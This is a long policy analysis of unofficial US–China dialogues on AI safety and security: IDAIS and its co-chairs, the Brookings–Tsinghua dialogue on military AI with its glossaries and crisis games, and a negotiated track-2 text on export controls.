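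The access in Shanghai was easier to check. Participants again met senior officials and executives after their discussions. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, together with Yao and two American technology executives. Chen is one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, points out that the official summary does not reveal which risks they discussed. It also describes this as apparently Hinton's first visit to China. A visit of that kind could well have earned him a Politburo meeting without any help from IDAIS. (It also suggests that he signed the 2024 Beijing statement from abroad.)

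Signatures are stronger evidence. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. This was unusual, since IAPS, an American think tank, knew of fewer Chinese than American AI company leaders who had warned about catastrophic risk. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice. Nobody from Zhipu signed in Shanghai, six months after the US government put the company on its Entity List, though there is no evidence that the listing was the reason.

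The most significant signatories in Shanghai were Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and his colleague Hu Naying. CAICT is a research academy under the industry ministry that helps write standards and evaluates AI systems. Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are. He may have been cautious or just busy, since he had a large conference to speak at that week.

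Ya-Qin Zhang makes the boldest claim about influence on policy. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he says that many governments, "including China", have used the statements as a "critical and credible source" for their policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is also a convener, and he does not name any of the policies.

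Chinese documents support him somewhat, but less than the quotation suggests. The organisers of the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. According to Concordia AI, the plan's safety provisions include emergency response and shared platforms for testing that countries would mutually recognise. Ten months earlier, the Venice signatories had asked for contingency plans and mutual recognition of safety frameworks. But Concordia AI lists no red lines, compulsory registration or safety cases among the provisions. The plan also came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and nobody has said which ministry will carry it out.

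The London participants may in turn have borrowed from the action plan. It called for a global framework for sharing information about threats, and they asked for something similar nine months later.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025, is a closer match in wording. It contains red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. These cover most of the Beijing red lines and include the early warnings of Venice, where two of the laboratory's researchers were signatories. But it is unclear where the ideas originated. Zhou had proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings, so he could have taken the red lines from IDAIS and given it the idea of early warnings. Western developers also had similar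 frameworks by then. The framework is a laboratory's guideline for developers, and no government has made it binding.

CAICT's own safety commitments for Chinese companies show that policy can fall well short of what people sign. The revised version, also released the day after the Shanghai dialogue, added promises to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in global discussions of AI safety. Both are broadly consistent with the Shanghai statement, but the revision must have been under way before anyone signed it. The commitments remain voluntary, although Wei and Hu had just endorsed mandatory evaluations.

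Personal connections are easier to document. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. All three had signed IDAIS statements before the association launched in February 2025, and the Venice signatories had urged governments to fund such institutes. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as the result of years of positioning by people inside China's AI policy world. IDAIS may have helped them, but they had their own reasons to build it. Zhang's claim is therefore plausible about ideas and contacts but unproven for any particular regulation.

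In July 2025 Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, ran an approving report on what it called IDAIS's "Shanghai Consensus". It described the earlier "Beijing Consensus" as a call for the industry to fit AI with a tightening headband, like the magic one that controls the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel. Fourteen months later Hu Xijin, the Global Times' former editor, called Amodei's proposed slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. Yao's name may not explain why IDAIS was received more favorably, because Amodei had also asked Washington to cut off China's chips, which IDAIS had never done.

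### Is the agenda Western?

A sceptic in Beijing could say that Yao and Zhang lend their names to an agenda that Westerners prepare, and decent evidence supports this. The secretariat is an American non-profit with Western directors. Four of its staff signed the Venice statement and three signed the Shanghai one. Tsinghua AIR labels the English version of the London statement as the original and the Chinese version as a translation. Even Yao's own institute, Tsinghua IIIS, calls SAIF the organiser in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

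SAIF also does research that may shape the agenda. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui of SAIF and his co-authors recommended that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors. Eleven months later, these were the main subjects in London. Many other people had the same concerns by then, so the secretariat may have predicted the agenda rather than set it.

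The organisers stress who called the dialogue. They say that the two Chinese conveners helped found the series, that Chinese institutions have co-hosted two of the five meetings, and that SAIF takes no money from the companies that would gain from slowing a rival. Tsinghua's accounts agree that Yao and Zhang were co-initiators. Huanqiu went further and listed Yao's Shanghai institute first among the hosts, ahead of SAIF, while IDAIS's own page names SAIF as the host and the Chinese institutions as partners. Each side evidently likes to present the dialogue as its own, which suggests that both feel some ownership of it.

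This answers the charge about names better than the one about drafting. A stronger reply is that the concerns were never only Western, so an American secretariat did not have to persuade the Chinese scientists who already shared them that the problem was real. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, several years before IDAIS existed. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, writing from two institutes in Beijing, make their own case for red lines against existential risk.

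Whoever writes the first draft still has an advantage in settling the details, where much of the politics lies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work together on verifiable safety. But Dong warns that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics, which will persist in decisions about where red lines are placed and where test data comes from.

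The two versions of the London statement contain small signs of Chinese editing. The English says states should "commit to prevention efforts", while the Chinese says they should commit to making those efforts together. The English also recommends "domestic capacity" to evaluate models, for which the Chinese uses *zizhu* (roughly "independent" or "self-directed"), a word Chinese officials favour when they talk about technological self-reliance. A translator could have made both choices without asking anyone, but the recommendation itself suits Beijing because a country that tests its own models does not have to give foreign evaluators access to them.

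The London statement also omits an awkward demand made by the Beijing and Venice signatories, who wanted access to markets to depend on meeting global standards. Chinese participants may have opposed it, or it may have had little to do with terrorists and hackers. The organisers would answer the objection better by publishing what participants had removed from a draft, and at whose request, than by adding another famous signature.

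### Whose priorities are in the statements?

The Shanghai dialogue ended the day before Chinese leaders set out their own priorities in the same city, which makes comparison easy.

| Subject | IDAIS statements | Chinese official statements and the action plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with monitoring afterwards | Testing systems that countries mutually recognise |
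| Open models | Registration in 2023, filtered training data in 2026 | A compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source developers |
| International home | New institutions, with no stated tie to the UN | The UN at the centre |
| Developing countries | General support for sharing AI's benefits | Help with building capacity and closing the "AI divide" |

Premier Li Qiang and the Shanghai signatories agreed most clearly on human control. Li told the conference that humans should always control AI, and the signatories had just devoted a statement to how humans might lose that control. But Li had made similar remarks the year before, so he did not need IDAIS to suggest the idea.

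They differ most over access to AI. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, Science Minister Yin Hejun called technological monopolies and AI divides major challenges. IDAIS signatories have never complained of monopolies. On poorer countries, their statements mainly express a general wish to share the benefits, though in London they also requested extra attention to regions with weak biological defences. Chinese leaders have since kept to their own priority. In July 2026, Xi urged delegates to help countries of the "Global South" close the divide, Lingua Sinica reports.

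The IDAIS statements therefore reflect the concerns of a group of scientists more than those of the Chinese government, and they don't reflect Washington's concerns either. According to Tanner and colleagues, the White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The compulsory tests and international audits that Bengio and Yao have endorsed would have been as out of place in her speech as in Yin's.

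## Whom do the co-chairs speak for?

Scientists who represent neither government can still reassure one of them if people there trust them. None of the four IDAIS conveners has an official mandate, so any reassurance has to rest on their reputations. Yao has an excellent reputation in Beijing, based partly on the subject that worries people who suspect containment. Bengio's standing there is harder to judge, and neither man has an obvious following among the Republicans who govern in Washington.

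### Andrew Yao

Yao did his best-known work on the theory of algorithms in the 1970s and spent most of his career in the United States. He moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship. Ling's *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship* describes the letters Yao and Xi Jinping exchanged to mark Yao's twentieth year at Tsinghua. Yao wrote that he was determined to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Xi replied in June 2024 that Yao had "transformed your love for the country into actions to serve it".

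Xi also urged Yao to help China achieve "high-level self-reliance" in science and technology (Mo and Yan, 2024, *Xi urges more contributions to education*, China Daily). Self-reliance is Beijing's answer to the American chip controls, so a hardliner would find it difficult to accuse Yao of helping Washington hold China back. Yao also runs Tsinghua University's College of AI, which was set up in April 2024 to seek "major innovative breakthroughs" in the foundations of AI, according to the college. A slowdown that hurt Chinese research would hurt his own college, and in Kydd's models that kind of stake makes a go-between believable.

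Xi's letter to Yao came three months after Yao signed the Beijing red lines, so signing evidently had not damaged his standing with Xi. But Xi praised Yao's teaching and research, not his warnings about AI.

Yao's own public remarks can be much milder than the statements he signs. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, he said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage, and that the world economy could grow from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if AI made everybody ten times as efficient (Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). An official who knew Yao only from that speech might not guess that he had called for emergency shutdown procedures. One speech is weak evidence, but it suggests that he adjusts his message to the audience.

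Yao is open about the dialogue at home. Tsinghua publicised the London statement under his name and titles in June 2026. Tsinghua IIIS also reported that Fynn Heide, who runs the IDAIS secretariat, brought a delegation to Yao's college that March for a joint seminar on AI safety. The university apparently sees the connection as an asset.

### Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying

Zhang, a former president of Baidu, has credibility with business. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, he spoke openly about loss of control and existential risk, and proposed that 10 percent of AI research and development go to safety (Concordia AI, 2024). Nine months earlier, at Ditchley Park, he had signed a request for at least a third. The legal scholar Ji Weidong supported the larger figure at the Shanghai forum, so it was possible to propose it there. Zhang may have had a better idea of what Chinese companies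 would accept. Still, a Western participant who relied on his signature would have overestimated what he was asking for in China.

Xue and Fu regularly participate in IDAIS but do not convene it, and they are closer to the state than the conveners are. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry backs, so he can take an argument to officials without being invited. Fu, the former vice foreign minister, signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to AI Safety China. She has also publicly criticised Western governments, including in Paris, which probably makes her calls for cooperation safer to repeat in Beijing.

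When Xue or Fu supports a proposal, that closeness makes it difficult for foreigners to tell whether they are hearing a personal conviction or a position that the government already finds convenient.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio is Canadian and works in Montreal. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) describes him as the most cited living scientist. He holds no US office and does not answer to the US government, and unlike Amodei, he does not run a company that would profit if Chinese competitors fell behind. But Canada is an American ally, and Bengio has said openly which political system he prefers.

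Bengio's September 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy, *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, appeared under a call to act "to protect democracy, human rights, and our very existence". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in mid-2024, he counted himself among those "who believe that democratic institutions are much better than autocratic regimes" at protecting human rights. He warned that advanced AI could help autocrats stay in power and might even lead to "an autocratic world government". These passages would be enough for a Chinese editor to present him as a partisan of the West.

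The rest of the 2024 essay is more even-handed. Bengio writes that the Chinese also fear American use of AI against them, and that this fear pushes their government to go faster. He argues that "we are in the same boat when it comes to x-risk" because nobody's political preferences will matter if humanity loses control of a superintelligent system. He also thinks poorer countries would join a treaty only if it stopped anyone from using AI to dominate others, "including economically", and shared the benefits, a position Chinese diplomats could adopt with few changes.

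Bengio's views on chips are more politically sensitive. He writes that few companies make the most advanced ones, which gives governments "a possible handle on these chips". *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024), written that October for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American foreign-policy forum, repeats the idea that having so few manufacturers could help. In both essays he wants to verify a treaty using chips that run only code approved by an authority both sides have chosen. He doesn't say in either essay whether Washington should keep its export controls, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably worry about what Washington would do with the mechanism if the treaty collapsed.

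His more recent comments put less weight on the contest between democracy and autocracy. On November 24, 2025, Bengio wrote that AI "bridge powers", countries that may soon be unable to build frontier AI alone, needed to work together. The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone in the race* reports his view that Canada should join with like-minded democracies or face domination by the United States, China and their technology giants. That group would exclude China, but his warning applies to both superpowers.

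Yoshua Bengio seems to have given his latest position on direct talks in a Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*. "The US has to sit down with China," he said, adding that China has even more reason to want this because the leading models are American. Under his plan, each government would have its own companies test for dangerous abilities, starting with cyberattacks, and hold back models that allowed them. Unlike Amodei's plan, this does not begin with cutting off China's supply of chips.

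There is little direct evidence of how Chinese officials view this, but they have not treated Bengio as unwelcome. He spoke at the same Shanghai forum as Zhang in July 2024, after opening remarks from a city government official. His funding may be easier to criticize, since Pugwash's critics made a great deal of a single donor. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, has nearly $30 million from backers including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to The Decoder. These three donors are American.

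### The selection problem

People who agree to convene a dialogue on catastrophic AI risk already think the risk is worth discussing. Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. So did Zeng Yi, who also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that May, according to MIRI. Both had therefore stated their concern publicly months before IDAIS first met, so their agreement there revealed little new.

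Yao and Zhang's participation as co-chairs is weak evidence of what other senior AI scientists in China think. Suppose there are 200 such scientists (an invented number). The organisers could find two co-chairs whether 100 of those scientists took catastrophic risk seriously or only ten did. A signature from someone who had publicly dismissed the risk would be much more informative.

The problem is worse for the suspicion of containment than for beliefs about risk, because a co-chair who fears human extinction might accept an agreement that is bad for China to prevent it. A sceptic could therefore believe Yao is loyal and sincere and still discount his recommendation.

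Chinese experts with different priorities are easy to find. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports talks on high-risk issues, but AI Safety China quotes her warning that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting things like open-source models and scientific exchange. At the 2024 Shanghai forum, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan called China a "leading follower" whose regulation needs to foster development. Companies can be even warier. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms declined to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip in July 2026. But meeting a congressional delegation is much riskier for these companies than meeting a group of professors, and several Chinese companies had contributed to the Singapore Consensus two months earlier.

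How Chinese signatories are selected matters less for Western audiences. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalls influential people claiming that China did not care about AI risk or was unlikely to act on it. A few eminent Chinese signatories, even if unrepresentative, are enough to refute the claim that China did not care.

Defenders of joint convening can also reply that an advocate doesn't need to be representative. A respected insider who is already convinced can take the argument to meetings that no foreigner attends. Xue's committee and the leading roles he, Yao and Zeng hold in China's AI safety association show that such people have access. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had a similar advantage as long as they kept the leader's favour, and Xi's letter suggests that Yao has his.

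Evidence that the co-chairs have changed anyone's mind is harder to find. On September 18, 2026, five days after it denounced Amodei, the Global Times ran a commentary describing AI risks as "inherently shared by all humanity". *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) resembles the insiders' argument, but it opens with a poll at a Yale School of Management event, where 93 percent of attendees, chief executives from various industries, called AI safety threats real. That writer, at least, turned first to American executives rather than a Chinese co-chair as an authority on whether the danger was real.

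### How a Chinese co-chair looks from Washington

The qualifications that make a Chinese scientist credible in Beijing can count against him in Washington. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on AI's existential risks. Max Tegmark and David Krueger attended in person, and Xue and Zeng joined online (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026)). Critics objected to the Chinese speakers. Sanders convened the panel alone, but a jointly convened dialogue could face the same objection because it must also include Chinese speakers.

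Fox News (2026) introduced Xue as a professor at "CCP-funded" Tsinghua and pointed to his committee's ties to the science ministry. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" while Beijing was shutting American companies out of Chinese AI. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, respected Sanders' concerns about AI but thought them overstated, and objected only to partnering with "foreign adversaries" to discuss them. Senator Dave McCormick called the event "crazy", citing Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property (Fox).

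Some critics went further and accused Beijing of using AI safety to slow America down. The previous month, Sanders had proposed a federal ban on new AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules, which gave critics a concrete reason to connect the panel with a slowdown. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* claims that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against the data centres through Sanders. The chip controls similarly give Chinese critics a reason to connect Western safety talk with containment.

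Domino Theory reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In May, Bessent announced his own AI talks with China. Perhaps he saw a difference between negotiating with Chinese officials and letting Chinese professors advise Congress, but it must also have mattered that a political opponent issued the invitation.

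Xue used the event to reject the idea of a US–China race. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a real geopolitical rivalry but asked for "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from his institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gives Chinese and foreign readers a fuller version. In it, the zones cover safety research, mutual recognition of standards and shared monitoring of risks, and Xue also asks for joint help for developing countries. The institute was proud of his appearance, which American conservatives considered a scandal.

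Sanders answered his critics by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). Democrats appealed for official talks that September (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026)). Support from one party may not protect a dialogue when the other party governs.

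Participants also face more concrete risks. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models with an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", a part of China's military. Two Zhipu leaders signed IDAIS statements in 2024, and an organiser who invited them now would have to explain the invitation to Congress. Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, American engineers also have good reason to discuss only published work when someone from the company is present. At a House hearing in June, a speaker warned that exchanges and partnerships could help Beijing collect information or identify people to co-opt (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The speaker was not discussing AI dialogues, but the warning could easily apply to them.

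These pressures have not stopped the meetings. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco and met technology companies in New York and Washington. Ng said the Americans especially wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did (Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). The Trump administration was then considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

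Organisers have mostly responded by removing what critics could easily attack. IDAIS, for example, names its signatories and refuses money from AI companies. This helps counter charges of secrecy or commercial capture, but not the objection that a Chinese co-chair answers to the Party.

IDAIS also has no American equivalent of Yao. Of its two Western conveners, only Stuart Russell works in the United States, and neither has anything like a letter of praise from the president. The organisers could look for a third Western convener with standing among Republicans, but that person would probably have a record of supporting tough policies on China, which Beijing would notice.

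## How have Brookings and Tsinghua run one dialogue together since 2019?

In October 2019, John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Fu Ying opened a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu chaired. Allen, the American lead, had security credentials that IDAIS's conveners lack. He is a retired four-star Marine general and former head of NATO forces in Afghanistan, according to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. The two institutes had held 14 rounds by February 2026.

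Brookings and Tsinghua run the dialogue as equals, and each chooses its own delegation. They usually meet in a third country, so the dialogue combines joint ownership with a more or less neutral venue.

### Two teams, Western money

Participants described the dialogue's origins in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings approached Fu after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Andrew Forrest, founder of the Australian charity Minderoo Foundation, traced the idea to an earlier conversation he had with "a very senior leader". In both accounts a Westerner had the idea first, but the Chinese side helped shape the work from the start.

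CISS named 17 members of its team in its *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), including two retired senior colonels and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. It added that "a few important team members" preferred not to be identified. Xiao said the Chinese experts also meet among themselves between rounds, so people who never travel can still contribute.

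The American team has included former officials, academics and people from industry. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, later became its head. CISS (2024) reported that the speakers and moderators at the dialogue's June 2024 meeting in Bali included a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic. The distinction between official and unofficial was therefore rather weak on both sides.

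The two teams set much of the agenda by exchanging proposals. Before the early rounds, they also exchanged memos on the same subjects. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other doesn't understand these failures, each has a reason to rush to deploy its own weapons before the other deploys unsafe ones. The memos gave each team evidence that the other had thought about the problem.

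Both named donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, are Western. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Kahl and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass wrote in April 2024, credits them both. In January 2025, Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo but stressed that Brookings was independent of its donors. Forrest then gave a speech promoting his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". Pugwash's organisers had a harder time separating their work from Cyrus Eaton's opinions. CISS does not seem to mind the Western funding, since it publicly thanks Minderoo for its support.

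The first round was in Beijing, and later rounds took place online during the pandemic and in Munich, Bali, Venice and Dubai. Hass and Kahl loosely described the venues as "neutral countries", though they included China itself and two American allies, Germany and Italy. Germany also joined Pax Silica in 2026. Munich was convenient because many security experts already go there each February for its annual conference. More importantly, neither team had to enter the other's country, which probably made attendance easier for retired officers. These meetings were not neutral hosting, because none of the host governments set the agenda.

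CISS uses a different arrangement with Europe. Its *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026) describes four rounds in 2024 and 2025 that CISS organised with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. CISS may have worked with a mediator because Europe has no obvious equivalent of Brookings that could speak for a single delegation. The arrangement also suggests that CISS is flexible about who convenes a dialogue with it.

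### One glossary becomes two

The teams found early on that they used the same words to mean different things. CISS (2023) reported that in September 2023 they discussed 25 overlapping terms and planned to release a joint glossary. By the following spring, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42.

Brookings and Tsinghua published separate glossaries rather than a joint one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) links to its Chinese counterpart. Each team wrote its own definitions, drawing on its government's documents where it could, and added nine terms about AI risk in March 2025. China Daily reported that Kahl described the result as a "shared glossary", which makes it sound more unified than it was.

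Separate definitions can still be useful. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua scholar who worked on the Chinese glossary, said the aim was to learn why the two sides defined a term such as "meaningful human control" differently. The American definition of "existential risk," for example, covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's people, or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Without this work, a Chinese official could take "existential" to mean extinction and misunderstand what an American was proposing to prevent.

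Publishing the glossaries in parallel also protected the Chinese authors from being accused of adopting an American definition. But because neither side had to accept the other's definitions, the glossaries are weak evidence of agreement.

The American glossary also defines "dual-use technology", which covers goods with both civil and military uses, including "high-end electronics". This is the glossary's closest reference to the chip dispute, since Washington justifies its controls by citing the military uses of commercial chips.

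### Accidents without flags

The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with simple hypothetical cases and later ran full games. She wrote her scenarios so that players could not tell which country had caused an accident, and at in-person meetings she put Chinese and American experts on the same team. Both sides could then discuss how to stop a malfunctioning weapon from starting a war without first arguing about whose weapon it was.

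The Chinese and American teams also took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider said the differences between their choices revealed what each side feared most. At the Dubai round in November 2025, the exercises dealt with threats from non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

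Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, concluded that both countries should restrain their development and use of military AI, because nobody in the games wanted to lose control. He also thought it was easier to agree about AI safety than about cybersecurity, because safety was more technical. In cybersecurity, states accuse each other of breaking norms that are hard to verify.

The experts disagreed more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area. Hass had noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Lu doubted in January 2025 that current methods would lead to it. Dong attributed the gap partly to philosophy and partly to money, since Chinese start-ups have to earn revenue sooner than American ones. Xiao added that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about the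 question among themselves. An expert who doubts that AGI is coming has more reason to suspect that a request to slow down because of AGI is a pretext for containment.

### Mutual interest and mutual trust

In June 2026 Xiao and the American team member R. David Edelman appeared on stage together at a UN conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at the conference, Edelman told Hass that the dialogue took place in a context of "mutual interest", even though the two governments did not trust each other. He said both feared that AI could draw them into a war by accident or help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

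Xiao has been more hopeful about trust, at least among the participants. She said in 2025 that the teams had met their original aims and built "mutual understanding and the trust among our experts". She also said that political tension had slowed the work and that each new set of sanctions made the meetings more difficult. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a few dozen experts can learn to trust one another even if their governments do not.

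Attendance supports Xiao's view. CISS (2026) reported that more than 20 people took part in the fifth round, held online in October 2021, and more than 40 in the fourteenth, in Munich. Attendance may have risen as much because AI became more important as because of the format, but the Chinese experts clearly did not regard the meetings as a trap.

The suspicion of containment remained. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS report from June 2026, Xiao complained that Washington increasingly framed export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security. She urged it not to view every part of AI governance "through the framework of technological containment". Seven years of joint ownership of the dialogue had evidently not changed her mind about American policy, which is unsurprising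 because the policy had become stricter. The dialogue does seem to have helped her separate the policy from the American participants.

### Did the experts prepare the ground for officials?

Hass and Kahl wrote in 2024 that the teams had worked discreetly, in part to "help lay a path" for official talks. In February 2024, Sun Chenghao of CISS wrote in China-US Focus that unofficial dialogues had laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments. Forrest went further and credited the glossary with the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

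The dates partly support the claim about nuclear weapons. On April 5, 2024, seven months before the presidents made their statement, Hass and Kahl wrote that both teams agreed humans must make the final decision to use such weapons. CISS's interim report on the project, published the next day, covers risks, terms and scenarios but does not mention nuclear weapons, so the public record of that agreement in April came from the Americans. The Chinese team may have found the subject too sensitive to publish.

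Forrest's version is weaker. The teams published their glossaries on August 30, 2024, after the two governments had held their first official talks on AI. The glossaries came out before the nuclear statement, but the experts had reached their own understanding on nuclear weapons months before the glossaries, so publishing definitions cannot have produced that understanding.

Some evidence of how unofficial talks can reach governments comes from a different US–China series, on military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the American participants met Pentagon officials before one round and planned to meet them again afterwards. An anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the list of results from the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit, though that person had an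 obvious interest in believing this.

Even if the participant was right, several dialogues could share the credit. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) describes another, between a Chinese delegation that included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and an American one led by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers. So far the claims of influence come from participants and a donor. A serving official's account, or a government memo that used the experts' work, would make it possible to tell the dialogues' effects apart.

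The first official round also counts against the strong version of the claim. Hass called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. By then the Brookings and CISS teams had been discussing possible agendas for more than four years, but their governments made little use of any groundwork they had laid.

Edelman made the more modest claim that Track 2 experts can offer ideas that officials have no time to develop. He also said that governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away. That deniability makes it safe for a retired Chinese colonel to speak, but it also makes any influence on policy very hard to trace.

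### A text that both sides negotiate

The National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy that leaves a clearer record. At the end of each meeting, the two delegations negotiate a consensus text with recommendations, which the organisers send to agencies in both governments. According to the National Committee, it has organised the American side since the dialogue began in March 2019, but the Chinese partners have changed several times. The China-US Green Fund took over the Chinese side in 2022.

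| | Brookings and CISS | National Committee and Green Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Began | October 2019 | March 2019 |
| Recent heads of delegation | Colin Kahl; Xiao Qian often speaks for the Chinese side | Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence; Xu Lin, a former Chinese economic planning official |
| Recent venues | Third countries | Suzhou, Washington, Beijing |
| Main subject | Military AI | Chips, AI, data and wireless networks |
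| Usual output | Parallel glossaries and separate reports, with some joint articles | One negotiated text |
| Export controls | Not a main topic in published summaries | Detailed recommendations |

The National Committee describes the participants as evenly divided, but the October 2025 meeting in Beijing had 16 Chinese delegates and eight Americans. Travel probably explains much of the difference, as it did for IDAIS. Delegation size also matters less when both sides must agree on the wording, although a larger team can bring more expertise to the drafting. Xiao was among the Chinese delegates, so she has worked under both arrangements.

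### How the delegations handled export controls

At the time of the Beijing meeting, the United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips, and China had begun requiring licences to export rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue and agreed to delay several of their measures.

The resulting text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), records the view that the rare earth controls were "reciprocal actions" in response to American restrictions, but attributes it only to the Chinese participants. It also notes that the Trump administration's AI plan called for American technological dominance. The delegations did not try to settle who was to blame, and the word "containment" does not appear in the text.

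The Americans then recognised that the rare earth controls hurt American chipmakers and defence companies, and the Chinese acknowledged that their own retaliation could cost China market share. Both delegations wrote that they expected American restrictions on the most advanced AI chips to continue. This was a sober admission from a Chinese delegation that included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

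Their main proposal was to narrow the controls instead of abolishing them. Governments would sort products by civilian or military use, define national security concerns narrowly, and approve civilian goods faster. A joint technical body would clarify the criteria for export licences and set up a process for taking companies and technologies off control lists. The two countries would handle rare earths separately but along similar lines.

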